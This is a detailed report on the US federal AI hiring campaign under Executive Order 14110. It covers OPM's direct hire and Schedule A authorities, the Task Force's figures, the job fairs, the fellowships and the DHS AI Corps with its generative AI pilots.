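# The 2023–2024 US federal AI talent surge under Executive Order 14110

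## What the order asked for and how the campaign was organized

The National AI Talent Surge was a US government campaign to hire people who could build, test, buy and regulate artificial intelligence. It began on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order directs how agencies use their existing powers and money, but it cannot appropriate new money, and a later president can cancel it. President Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).

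The order contained more than a hundred requirements, most of them about subjects other than hiring, such as safety testing, privacy and civil rights. Hiring was covered in section 10.2, which was about two pages long. Much of that section concerned exceptions to the normal process for filling a federal job.

### How an ordinary federal hire works

Federal law sorts the executive branch's roughly two million civilian employees into three groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*: the competitive service, the excepted service and the Senior Executive Service, which is the top layer of managers. About two-thirds are in the competitive service, according to a Pew Research Center count cited by The Journalist's Resource. Congress created the competitive service with the Pendleton Act of 1883. Before then, people got federal jobs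 largely through party loyalty or personal connections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). This was replaced by open competition, in which an agency announces a vacancy, takes applications and compares the applicants' qualifications.

Every such job has a series and a grade. The series is the occupation and has a four-digit code, such as 1560 for Data Science. In 2023 there was no series specifically for AI, so a manager who wanted a machine-learning engineer had to classify the job as computer scientist (1550), IT specialist (2210) or something similar. The grade, from GS-1 to GS-15 on the General Schedule, sets the pay range.

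The personnel office then removes applicants who miss the minimum qualifications and rates and ranks the rest. *Federal Government Employment*, the Congressional Research Service's report on veterans' preference, describes two methods. Under numerical rating, each applicant gets a score out of 100 and the highest scorers go forward. Under category rating, the office sorts applicants into broad quality groups, and the manager picks from the top group.

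Veterans' preference applies to both. Eligible veterans get five or ten extra points under the first method and move to the head of their group under the second. A manager cannot pass over such a veteran for a non-veteran without filing a written objection and having it upheld, a rule that the Agriculture Department's animal and plant inspection service sets out in its hiring manual, *HRDG 4030*. For a manager with one particular specialist in mind, this is a real constraint. (OPM has since revised the ranking system, in *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025). The surge ran under the older rules.)

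Agencies can fill excepted service jobs outside this procedure, faster and with more discretion. These jobs fall under several lettered schedules, of which Schedule A matters most here.

Job security depends on the type of appointment. A new permanent employee in the competitive service normally spends the first year on probation, when the agency can dismiss them quickly and they have few rights of appeal. In the excepted service, the equivalent trial period lasts one or two years. Anyone who started a one-year probation after 20 January 2024 was still serving it when the new president took office. A term appointment has a fixed end date, typically up to four years away, and the agency can let it expire.

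### Section 10.2

The text of the order in the Federal Register sets most of its deadlines as a number of days after signature. Converted to dates, the hiring tasks look like this:

| Due | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 (45 days) | Directors of the White House science office (OSTP) and budget office (OMB) | Identify priority missions, the kinds of talent to recruit first, and faster hiring routes |
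| 14 December 2023 | White House deputy chief of staff for policy | Convene the Task Force |
| 14 December 2023 | USDS, PIF, US Digital Corps, OPM and agencies' own technology programs | Draw up recruitment plans and begin carrying them out |
| 29 December 2023 (60 days) | OPM | Review the need for flexible hiring, including direct hire authority, and grant it where appropriate; consider allowing temporary excepted service appointments |
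| 28 January 2024 (90 days) | OPM | Coordinate a pooled hiring action across agencies |
| 27 February 2024 (120 days) | OPM | Issue guidance on existing pay flexibilities and incentives |
| 27 April 2024 (180 days) | Task Force | Report to the president, with recommendations |
| 27 April 2024 | OPM | Issue skills-based hiring policy; set up a working group of recruiters and technical experts; review the qualifications for senior executives and civil engineers |
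| 27 April 2024 | Secretary of Defense | Report on gaps in defense AI talent, including obstacles to hiring certain noncitizens |
| 29 October 2024 (365 days) | OPM | Put new senior executive qualifications into use, as appropriate |

The order set no deadline for some duties. Agencies had to use every appropriate hiring authority, write job titles in plain language and expand AI training for existing staff. The council of chief data officers had to compile a library of ready-made job descriptions for data scientists. OPM was to work with the government's vetting council on ways to speed up background checks.

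Section 10.2 set no numerical hiring target. Biden called only for a "surge" and for hiring "rapidly". The closest thing to a target, more than 500 further hires through fiscal year 2025, came six months later from agencies' own plans. The order also provided no funding, and its closing provisions made everything in it subject to congressional appropriations. Most of the tasks with deadlines were reviews, plans and guidance. Only the recruitment plans and the pooled hiring action required recruiting to begin by a set date.

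The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked thirteen of the order's management and talent requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, seven of them from section 10.2. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it rated all thirteen fully implemented. OPM issued its memo on hiring authorities on 29 December and its pay guidance on 27 February, both on the last permitted day. GAO was testing whether an agency had evidence of doing what the order required, and some of the requirements were so limited that an agency could have earned the top rating without hiring anyone. For example, OPM could satisfy the clause on excepted service appointments by considering them, though it did go on to authorize them.

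For the pooled hiring action, ten specialists from nine agencies met to work out what skills a data scientist would need, and OPM posted one announcement in January 2024 on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site. In pooled hiring, candidates who pass the assessment and agree to share their applications go on a common list, and other agencies with similar vacancies can hire from it. The Performance.gov Team described the attraction for job seekers in *Hiring Tech Talent to Promote Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024) as the chance to apply once and be considered by several agencies.

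### The Task Force and its priorities

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, convened the AI and Tech Talent Task Force with OSTP and OMB on 17 November 2023, almost four weeks before the deadline. The task force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) lists members from OPM, the General Services Administration's technology arm, the White House office that handles political appointments, and the councils of agencies' personnel chiefs, chief data officers and chief AI officers. OMB gave GAO a slightly different list, which included the Office of the National Cyber Director, though the order named the director only as someone to consult.

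The Task Force met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. It worked to speed up and track hiring, while agencies and fellowship programs did the hiring itself. Officials told GAO that the Task Force had greatly streamlined hiring procedures, and they credited this for a substantial rise in applicants. These officials were assessing their own work, however, and publicity around the order could account for a good part of the rise.

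OSTP and OMB chose three priority areas for recruitment:

- **Using AI in government.** Recruits would find, pilot and launch uses of AI in public services.
- **Regulatory and policy capacity.** Recruits would write and enforce rules protecting rights, safety and privacy. The Task Force particularly sought people from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse and harm on technology platforms, because companies were cutting those teams.
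- **Research and development.** Recruits would build infrastructure and oversee federally funded research on advanced AI systems.

These are broad enough to cover nearly any AI job in government. OSTP and OMB narrowed them somewhat by giving priority to the tasks in the order, OMB's forthcoming rules on agencies' use of AI, and the regulation of AI. The offices concerned had approved that list by 12 December 2023. The Task Force told Biden that by April 2024 new employees had written policy on the government's use of AI and were advising on electrical grid resilience and faster permitting.

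The Task Force's report to the president is dated 26 April 2024, one day before it was due. The first of its ten recommendations was that Congress fund AI and technology staff. Others included improving USAJOBS for applicants, giving agency heads wider pay and hiring powers, and offering scholarships in exchange for government service. Several of the recommendations needed Congress to act, which an executive order cannot compel it to do.

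### Who counted as an AI hire

Section 10.2 uses the phrase "AI and AI-enabling talent" without defining it. OMB supplied a definition in March 2024, five months into the campaign, in its memo on agencies' use of AI. The category covers people whose positions and major duties are "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes". The Task Force's list of such roles runs from the obvious to the fairly distant:

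- data scientists, statisticians and computer scientists who build and test models
- software engineers who build the systems around them
- operations researchers, sociologists and economists who study the effects on society
- product managers and AI-focused program managers
- legal, privacy and civil rights professionals
- technical recruiters

There is a sensible case for the Task Force's broad list, since an agency with good engineers still needs a lawyer who can judge whether a benefits algorithm discriminates, and someone to recruit the engineers. But a total for "AI and AI-enabling" hires does not show how many of them can train a model. Agencies also reported their own numbers, so each one decided whether to count the borderline jobs it had filled. By November 2024, OPM (2024) was calling the people hired through the surge "AI Practitioners", which suggests a narrower group than the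 Task Force's list.

### ai.gov/apply

The campaign reached the public mainly through a web page. OMB officials told GAO that USDS built the page with OSTP and that it went live in October 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 the AI.gov site focused mainly on recruiting and read like a call to service.

The Biden-era version of the page, *Join the National AI Talent Surge*, briefly described the three priorities and linked to AI vacancies on USAJOBS and to the Defense Department's AI office, the DHS AI Corps, USDS, the fellowships, and xD, an emerging-technology team at the Census Bureau. Students had their own links, including one to a Defense Department scholarship that guarantees a job after graduation. At one stage, PIF, the US Digital Corps, and xD had all closed applications until their next annual round.

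By February 2024, ai.gov/apply had directed about 2,300 applications to four programs: USDS, PIF, the US Digital Corps and xD. But the Task Force reported more than 2,500 applications for AI and AI-enabling roles at PIF and the Digital Corps alone in the two weeks after the order, so either many people applied another way or the two counts measure different things. The Task Force called ai.gov/apply the "single front door" for AI professionals, but OPM and the White House also set up an "AI Portal" on USAJOBS, whose recruitment flyer describes USAJOBS as the "front door" to federal hiring.

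The recruiting page, ai.gov/apply, is gone, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *National AI Talent Surge* entry marks it as inactive. The Trump administration launched a new AI.gov in July 2025 around its own action plan, according to TheWrap's *Trump White House Launches AI Website, Shares Plan for 'Global Dominance'* (2025). In September 2026 Trump ordered the term "super intelligence", or SI, to replace "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). By October the AI.gov home page, now titled *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, linked to education programs and a youth competition but not to jobs. In May 2026 the USAJOBS search page for AI jobs still carried the Biden-era line about "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation".

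### The Tech to Gov job fairs

The Task Force also recruited through online job fairs that began outside government. A coalition led by the Tech Talent Project, a nonpartisan group, put on the fairs after the technology layoffs of 2023 (Government Executive, *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*, 2024). Jennifer Anastasoff, who had helped found USDS, left the White House in 2017, kept getting calls from officials looking for technical people, and later co-founded the group. At the fairs, agencies advertised vacancies, sorted through applicants and held one-to-one screening calls. Some made tentative offers the same day.

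The Task Force reported that 32 federal agencies promoted about 100 roles to 4,500 prospective applicants at the fall 2023 fair and made more than a hundred hires as a result. The fair covered technology jobs in general, so not all of those hires belong in the AI total. Government Executive reported in July 2024 that nearly 4,700 people had attended the four fairs the coalition had held. If 4,500 of them had attended the fall 2023 fair, the other three would have added fewer than 200 new people, but the April 2024 fair alone drew several times that. The Task Force may have counted people who registered or people whom the publicity reached.

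Attendance figures for the April 18 fair, which was limited to AI and AI-enabling jobs, also differ. The Task Force reported over 800 technologists, while OPM, which hosted the event with the coalition, later reported more than 1,700 registered attendees. Their counts of conversations nearly agree, with the Task Force reporting over 1,700 calls, interviews and other connections and OPM about 1,750. Neither body explained the difference in attendance, but the most likely explanation is that about half of those who registered attended and each spoke to two agencies on average.

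Demand was even higher at the October 2024 fair. More than 2,000 people registered, some 3,400 more joined a waiting list, and over 200 representatives of 30 federal agencies held about 3,000 conversations. OPM's November summary gave no hiring figure for either 2024 fair. OPM had planned three fairs for fiscal year 2025, with the second on 20 March 2025 (evidently misprinted as "2024" in the announcement), two months after the change of administration.

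## The faster hiring rules agencies were given

Agencies that met good candidates at job fairs still had to appoint them under federal hiring law. On 29 December 2023, OPM gave agencies two faster ways to do this in a memo titled *Government-wide Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Agencies could use direct hire authority for technical staff and temporary Schedule A appointments for people who would support that staff.

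### Direct hire authority

With direct hire authority, an agency can appoint any qualified applicant without rating and ranking all the applicants. According to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, this requires a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. OPM authorized direct hiring for AI jobs on the basis of critical need.

The memo covered four job series. It left out data science because in September 2023, a month before Biden's order, OPM had already added data science and operations research to an older direct hire authority for scientific and technical jobs. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force later listed all six series as a response to the order, which slightly overstates the order's effect.

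| Authority | Job series | Grades | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs (December 2023) | IT specialist (2210), computer scientist (1550), computer engineer (0854), management and program analyst (0343) | GS-9 to GS-15 | 31 December 2028 |
| Scientific and technical jobs (AI-related series added September 2023) | Data scientist (1560), operations research (1515) | GS-11 to GS-15 | 29 September 2024, later extended to 31 December 2028 |

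OPM can end either authority sooner. Under Section 10.2, OPM was to review the four series at every General Schedule grade, but it started at GS-9, which left out most people applying straight from a bachelor's degree.

The authority was also much narrower than the surge's category of "AI and AI-enabling" roles. For management and program analysts, OPM required work on designing and developing systems that use machine learning, so an analyst who only wrote AI policy would probably not have qualified. The authority didn't cover lawyers either, because direct hire applies only to the competitive service and federal lawyers generally work in the excepted service.

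Suppose a machine-learning engineer who is not a veteran applies for a GS-14 computer scientist job. Under the ordinary hiring process, the personnel office checks her qualifications, compares her with the other applicants and puts her in the top group. If an eligible veteran is also in that group, the manager cannot choose her over the veteran without a successful written objection.

Under direct hire, the agency must still advertise the job on USAJOBS, check that applicants are qualified, and give priority to certain federal employees who have lost their jobs. The manager can then offer the job to a qualified applicant without waiting for a ranking, even if a qualified veteran has also applied. The applicant must still meet the citizenship and suitability requirements and pass a background check, which direct hire does not shorten. A new hire in a permanent job normally serves a year's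 probation, as in ordinary hiring.

OPM also told agencies to select qualified applicants roughly in the order they applied. This presumably stops managers from informally ranking applicants in a way that ignores veterans' preference. But the rule suits specialist hiring poorly, because a manager usually wants the strongest engineer, not the first adequate one. An agency can partly avoid this problem by setting demanding qualifications at the start.

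The Task Force reported in April 2024 that agencies had used direct hire for about 30% of AI and AI-enabling job announcements since the order. The period began two months before the memo, and the announcements probably included jobs that direct hire could not cover, which may explain why the share looks low for a power designed for AI hiring. The figure may also include uses of older direct hire authorities, such as the one for cybersecurity.

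The 30% refers to job announcements, not people hired. A single announcement for the DHS AI Corps could fill dozens of jobs, while another might fill none. The Task Force did not report how many people agencies hired this way or how many days they saved. OPM could ask agencies how they were using the authority, and their answers might have supplied both figures.

### Temporary staff under Schedule A

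OPM limited the Schedule A authority to non-technical staff who would help an agency carry out the order. These staff might assess the agency's AI capacity, run workforce studies or help bring technical recruits on board. An agency could appoint someone for one year and renew the appointment once, for a maximum of two years. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) reported that the authority itself would last through 2028. The Interior Department implemented both this authority and direct hire through its bulletin *PB 24-02 Hiring Authorities for Advancing Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

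In April 2024, the Task Force told Biden that agencies could fill these positions for up to four years, but two years is the better-supported figure. There is no sign that OPM had changed the rule. In its November 2024 list of actions under the order, OPM described only the December 2023 authorization and called the positions temporary. The Task Force may have confused them with term appointments, which often run for up to four years.

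This made Schedule A poorly suited to building lasting capacity. An agency could use it to hire someone to plan the recruitment of data scientists, but not to hire the data scientists themselves. A one-year appointment made in early 2024 also came up for renewal in early 2025, as the new administration was arriving.

### The pooled data scientist recruitment

In January 2024, OPM advertised a pooled recruitment for several agencies under a government-wide direct hire authority. The authority was almost certainly the one for scientific and technical jobs, because the December memo did not include data science. OPM's *Cross-Government Hiring* (2025), the form for requesting names from the pool, describes a permanent GS-14 job.

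Applicants filled in a questionnaire and sent in their transcripts. Subject-matter experts then reviewed their resumes for three kinds of experience: writing code that used machine-learning models, analyzing data with a variety of tools, and working with colleagues or clients to identify their needs. Candidates also needed a relevant degree, or at least 30 semester hours of relevant coursework plus experience. A self-taught programmer with no college credits would not have qualified, despite the campaign's emphasis on skills.

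The expert review made the process more credible, but it took time. OPM expected to issue the lists of qualified candidates in April 2024, about three months after it posted the job. An agency could then see the names only if it had a funded vacancy. It also needed a trained coordinator to handle the list and a form certifying that its job required all three kinds of experience. It had to classify its own version of the job before it could select anyone.

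OPM has not published a hiring total for this pool, though it called the recruitment "large-scale" in November 2024. The closest figures are in OPM's *Agency Priority Goals*, which covers all its pooled and shared recruitment. In fiscal year 2024, OPM launched 18 such actions, four more than planned, and agencies made 96 hires, about five per action, against a target of 350. Unless the data scientist pool did far better than the others, it produced only a few hires by September 2024.

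In the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, a former OMB official explains why agencies often ignored lists like these. Some did not trust screening they had not run, and the certification step led them to screen candidates again. Many hiring managers never heard that a list existed, and the hiring software did not prompt them to look for one. Others asked for candidates and then moved slowly or changed their plans, so some candidates dropped off the lists before anyone made them an offer.

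Pooling can work when senior officials push it. According to the same article, the Biden administration's infrastructure hiring, which OPM ran with seven agencies, produced roughly 5,000 hires. The Agriculture Department hired 39 personnel specialists from a single list. For the data scientist recruitment, experts from nine hiring agencies helped define the skills, a practice the article's author recommends, but each agency still had to arrange its own interviews and offers.

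The pool was still available in February 2025, but President Trump had by then frozen federal hiring, so officials who wanted the names had to confirm that their vacancy was exempt, for example because it concerned national security, immigration enforcement or veterans' benefits. By June 2026 OPM was promoting other lists. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, its director, Scott Kupor (2026), counted 3,529 available candidates, many of them in technology, but did not include the 2024 data scientist pool. Kupor also told agencies to check existing pools before advertising similar jobs, evidently because some still did not.

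### What agencies could pay

A faster offer is of limited use if the candidate turns it down over the salary. The Task Force conceded that government could not match private pay for technical roles. OPM's guidance of 27 February 2024 set out what agencies could do under existing law, which GAO summarized. The main options were:

- payments to recruit someone, persuade them to relocate or keep them from leaving
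- help with student loans
- a higher starting salary within the grade for a candidate with superior qualifications
- "critical position pay", a higher rate for jobs that need exceptional expertise
- waivers of the normal limits on recruitment, relocation and retention payments

Agencies could use most of these without OPM's approval, according to CDO Magazine's *OPM Issues Guide for Federal Agencies Hiring AI Talent* (2024). The guidance also covered telework, remote work and flexible schedules, which cost less and may have mattered as much to some applicants.

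But OPM was describing powers that agencies already had. It could not raise the legal ceilings, and agencies had to pay for any incentives from their own budgets. OPM's *The Biden-Harris Record* (2025) reports more than 200 special salary rates and only eight waivers of the normal limits on relocation and retention payments in fiscal year 2024. These figures cover the whole government, so they do not show how many AI specialists benefited.

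Larger changes needed approval from Congress. OPM sent Congress a proposal to raise the limits on special salary rates for cyber, IT, science and engineering jobs, and on critical position pay and student loan repayments. The proposal would also have let agencies approve larger retention payments without asking OPM, and would have created new payments for critical skills and on-call work. Separately, the Task Force suggested that Congress give agency heads flexible hiring and pay powers for AI staff, like those that already existed for cybersecurity.

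In January 2026, the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service was still asking for federal pay that varied by occupation and followed the market (*How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies*, 2026).

### The missing forecast

Congress had already asked OPM for much of the groundwork for a hiring surge. The AI in Government Act, passed in December 2020, required OPM to identify the skills needed for AI jobs and to create a job series for AI or update an existing one. OPM also had to estimate how many employees at each federal agency held AI-related jobs and forecast how many each agency would need in two and five years.

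OPM delivered the list of skills in July 2023, just over a year late, according to MeriTalk. At a House hearing on 17 January 2024, Representative Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, complained that OPM had neither identified the gaps in AI talent nor created a job series. GAO, however, rated the job series requirement partly implemented.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who directs the university's RegLab, saw the same weakness in the surge. In remarks to Nextgov/FCW republished by Stanford Law School, he praised OPM for granting direct hire authority but criticized its "puzzling delays and lack of transparency" over the 2020 law. He warned that without a forecast and a job series, the talent surge could become a "talent blip". In a March essay, Ho (2024) added that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates went into public service.

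The point about the forecast is the strongest of these. Direct hire can help an agency fill a vacancy, but not decide how many positions to create or at what level. The surge's plan for more than 500 further hires added up what agencies reported, and the same agencies said they needed over 350 people beyond that. No independent estimate was available to compare with either figure. The share of doctorates is a weaker guide because many of the jobs did not require a doctorate.

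OPM had a reasonable defense for not creating an AI job series. It had found people doing AI work in many occupations and concluded that neither one new series nor several would suit agencies' different needs. In April 2024 it issued guidance on how to classify AI jobs and assess applicants for them. Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024) reports that OPM identified AI work in nearly 30 job series and listed 14 technical and more than 40 general competencies.

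This helped managers write job descriptions and partly addressed the confusing titles that put off applicants from industry. Michael Boyce, director of the DHS AI Corps, complained in GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent* that many AI specialists did not know what an "IT specialist" was. The Corps had advertised for an "artificial intelligence technology expert" instead, which showed that an agency could fix the title without waiting for a new occupational series.

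But the guidance did not supply the headcount or the forecasts. OPM has since begun requiring agencies to include a detailed hiring projection in their annual staffing plans, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance*. These projections could eventually provide some of the missing information, but in January 2026 the Partnership for Public Service still found that Congress was getting too little information on agencies' talent gaps and hiring problems.

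### The authority after the order's revocation

The direct hire authority for AI jobs remained in place after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted it. On 24 August 2026, nineteen months after the revocation, OPM's website still listed the authority with its original expiry date of 31 December 2028 and still described it as supporting the order.

Revoking the order did not cancel the direct hire authority, because OPM's power to grant it comes from a statute. The order had only told OPM to review the need for direct hire and use that power where appropriate. OPM could still withdraw the authority at any time. The status of the Schedule A authority is less certain. OPM had also set it to run through 2028, but its purpose was to staff the implementation of the revoked order.

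Jennifer Anastasoff, the Tech Talent Project's co-founder, had worried about a different effect of repeal. She told Government Executive in July 2024 that it mattered to have a president say this kind of hiring was important. Her concern proved justified during the 2025 hiring freeze, when an agency could still have direct hire authority but be unable to fill a job.

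## The technology fellowships and the DHS AI Corps

Agencies could use the new rules to hire AI specialists themselves, but Biden's order also relied on programs that already recruited technologists. It named the US Digital Service (USDS), the Presidential Innovation Fellows (PIF) and the US Digital Corps, which each recruit people for a limited time and place them with other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead used direct hire authority to build its own team, the DHS AI Corps.

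### Whom the three programs hired

USDS began in August 2014 and worked from the White House. It hired senior technologists to improve the services agencies provide to the public. USDS's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) describes these technologists as professionals on short-term appointments who bring private-sector methods into government. In April 2024 USDS employed more than 200 people, including support staff.

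PIF also recruits senior people, but a fellow spends one year inside a single agency, advising its executives. The White House science office started the program in 2012. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for other agencies, has run it since 2013.

The US Digital Corps, which the Biden administration launched at GSA, offers people near the start of their careers two-year fellowships in cybersecurity, data science, design, product management or software engineering. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, GSA formally employed the fellows and lent them to partner agencies, after asking both for their preferences. Fellows who finish can move into permanent federal jobs. GSA (2024) reported that 95% of graduates from the first cohort (2022) had stayed in government.

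### How the 94 adds up

In April 2024 the AI and Tech Talent Task Force told Biden that the three programs were on track to bring in 94 people by the summer. The total comes from these figures for AI and AI-enabling roles:

| Program | Rise in applicants | Hired by 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDS | 2,325% | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| PIF | 604% | 21 | 13 | 34 |
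| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| All three | | 22 | 72 | 94 |

So the 94 included 22 people the programs had already hired. GAO, relaying what OMB had reported, wrote that agencies had hired over 150 people and that the government was on track to hire 94 "additional" professionals by summer. They were additional in that the Task Force listed the programs' hires separately from the 150. But a reader of GAO's sentence would expect 94 new hires after April, when the plan was for 72.

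The USDS figures appear to contain the same slip. The Task Force wrote that USDS would bring in eight "more" AI and AI-enabling experts by 1 May, but its table lists one person already hired and seven to come, which makes eight in total.

The percentages compare AI applicants with those in earlier recruitment cycles or periods, and the largest increase probably started from a very small number. USDS drew 3,109 new applicants, of whom 507 had AI or AI-enabling expertise. A rise of 2,325% means roughly 24 times as many applicants as before, so if it refers to those 507, only about 21 had applied in the earlier period. Still, 507 is a lot of applicants for about eight places. USDS hired 23 technologists during this recruitment drive, but the Task Force's table lists only one AI hire there by the end of March.

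The PIF figures show how loosely the "AI-enabling" label could be applied. PIF planned to hire 34 fellows in 2024, and the Task Force included all 34 in its table. Twenty-one of them were in a class that GSA's *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI* described as having a broad technology focus, with a separate AI class planned for the summer. One of the 21 was a user experience strategist who would work on national nutrition programs, a job that few people would consider part of an AI talent surge.

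The Task Force gave a breakdown outside its table, classing 35 of the 86 recruits at PIF and the Digital Corps as "AI-specific" and 51 as "AI-enabling". At most 43 of the 94 recruits were therefore AI specialists, even counting all eight at USDS.

GSA's programs came fairly close to their plans. PIF's summer class had 11 fellows instead of the planned 13. The Digital Corps welcomed 70 fellows in August 2024 instead of the planned 80. GSA said more than 40 would work on AI-related projects, compared with 52 in the Task Force's table. The Digital Corps had received more than 2,000 applications, a record for the program, so a shortage of applicants is unlikely to explain the gap.

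### The fellows' AI projects

The summer class was PIF's first to focus only on AI. GSA's *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence* lists three fellows at the Justice Department, two at the Defense Department and one each at six other agencies. Two of those six, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, are regulators, which fits the surge's priority on regulation.

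At the Energy Department, a fellow joined VoltAIc, an initiative to build AI tools that speed up permits for clean energy projects. Other fellows were to work on the electric grid and on using AI to widen access to justice without harming consumers. GSA published these descriptions as the fellows started, so they describe planned work.

There is better evidence of what an earlier fellow did. Olivia Zhu joined the government from the technology industry through PIF, then became an assistant director for AI policy at the White House science office. In GSA's announcement, Zhu described helping to shape both Executive Order 14110 and the later policy on agencies' use of AI. A one-year placement can matter a good deal if the fellow stays in government afterwards, as Zhu did.

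Some Digital Corps fellows went to DHS to apply AI to border, airport and maritime security, disaster recovery and drug seizures. GSA also highlighted projects to improve passport services and disaster aid applications, but did not describe either as an AI project.

USDS helped the Department of Veterans Affairs hire AI staff and helped the Social Security Administration bring AI into its operations. It also helped DHS set up three generative AI pilots. By then, DHS was recruiting its own AI specialists.

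### Recruiting the AI Corps

DHS launched the AI Corps on 6 February 2024 at an event in Mountain View, California, aiming to hire 50 AI experts that year. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas spoke to a small crowd of potential recruits on the same day that House Republicans tried and failed to impeach him, according to Axios' *Homeland Security seeks AI talent from Silicon Valley*.

The department modeled the Corps on USDS. Nextgov's *DHS launches hiring push for new AI Corps* (2024) reported that the Corps would belong to the office of the chief information officer, Eric Hysen, also the department's chief AI officer. Hysen told Federal News Network (2024) that his office would "farm [members] out" across DHS as needed. They would thus move between projects much as USDS staff did, but within one department.

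DHS offered senior jobs at GS-15, with salaries from $123,000 to $191,900. Hysen was counting on the department's work to attract people who could earn far more at a company. Another attraction was that members could work remotely from anywhere in the country, apart from some travel, at a time when many agencies were calling staff back to the office. Federal Times (2024) found that only about 400 of the more than 13,000 openings on USAJOBS, roughly 3%, were remote. Remote work was also among the topics people asked about most at the Mountain View event.

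An early DHS vacancy notice shows how the department used direct hire. The job, an IT specialist position, required no degree. Applicants had to show a year of experience equivalent to the next grade down, including work on products that used AI or machine learning, and an ability to lead teams and persuade senior officials. These requirements suited a senior product manager at least as well as a machine-learning researcher.

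Applicants also had to meet the basic requirements for every federal IT specialist: attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. DHS warned in a later questionnaire that it would reject anyone whose resume did not explicitly show these qualities. An accomplished engineer who had never applied for a federal job could easily have missed this requirement.

The notice was open for 60 days, but DHS planned to review qualified applicants every seven days and expected to make offers within 60 days of receiving applications. DHS could also share the applications with its other offices and with other agencies that had similar vacancies.

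DHS advertised again from 8 July to 6 September. In the questionnaire for that round, DHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology Expert* (2024), applicants picked the specialties that interested them and then named the one they most wanted to pursue. They also rated their own experience. DHS warned that their answers would be checked later in the selection process and that it could remove anyone who had overstated their qualifications.

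Interest grew quickly:

- In March 2024 DHS had more than 2,000 applications, according to MeriTalk (2024).
- In April Mayorkas put the number at over 3,000, as Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* later reported.
- A few weeks after taking charge of the Corps, its director, Boyce, in *Michael Boyce Advocates for Returning to DHS*, wrote that the first members had come from over 5,000 applications.
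- In June Mayorkas told Federal News Network of more than 6,000 "expressions of interest", which may include people who never applied.

Even the April figure meant 60 applications for each job, yet DHS had places to fill when it advertised again in July. Many of the applicants were presumably unqualified, and DHS still had to interview the rest and complete background checks.

### The director and the first members

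While working at OMB, Michael Boyce had helped write the part of Executive Order 14110 on the government's own use of generative AI. Boyce had started out at DHS, interviewing refugees in Kenya, Tanzania, Jordan and elsewhere for US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). Later jobs included running technology and innovation for that agency's humanitarian programs and working at USDS.

DHS announced the first ten members on 25 June 2024, 20 weeks after the launch:

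| Member | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Sadaf Asrar | AI expert for the National Center for Education Statistics; data science director at a contractor |
| Zach Fasnacht | Product manager at PricewaterhouseCoopers and Allstate; earlier at the Library of Congress |
| Pramod Gadde | Founder of healthcare startups, including one that used conversational AI in mental health care |
| Sean Harvey | Google product manager who led work on elections and misinformation at YouTube |
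| Jenny Kim | Product manager at McKinsey; earlier at the digital services of DHS and the Defense Department |
| Babatunde Oguntade | Data scientist at the contractor CACI; former Presidential Innovation Fellow |
| Christine Palmer | Chief technology officer of the US Naval Observatory |
| Stephen Quirolgico | Research scientist in AI and cybersecurity; earlier at the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
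| Raquel Romano | Engineering director at Fora; earlier at Google and USDS |
| Robin Rosenberger | Director of data and IT initiatives at the Defense Department's AI office |

This is an experienced group, and Harvey had the background in trust and safety that the Task Force had said the government needed. But at least seven of the ten had worked for the federal government before. Palmer and Rosenberger seem to have come straight from other federal jobs, which helped DHS without adding anyone to the government's total AI workforce. Boyce, Kim, Oguntade and Romano had all served in a digital service or fellowship, so the older programs were supplying the AI Corps with people who already knew how government worked.

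Hiring picked up after June. DHS had hired 31 people by the end of October, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024). By mid-December it had hired 39, with six or eight more on the way, Mayorkas said in Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff* (2024). If all of them joined, the Corps would have had 45 to 47 members as the administration ended, just under its goal.

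### What the Corps worked on

DHS had announced its three generative AI pilots in March 2024, before it named any members of the Corps. It finished testing them by October. Each used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT:

- **Disaster planning.** The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a model draft plans that state and local governments could use to prepare for disasters. It concluded that it first needed to help users understand AI and get their feedback.
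- **Criminal investigations.** Homeland Security Investigations used models to summarize reports and find key terms across documents. It found that open-source models gave it the flexibility to experiment.
- **Officer training.** USCIS used a model to train officers to interview refugees and asylum seekers. Officers who took part liked it, and DHS began looking at other training uses.

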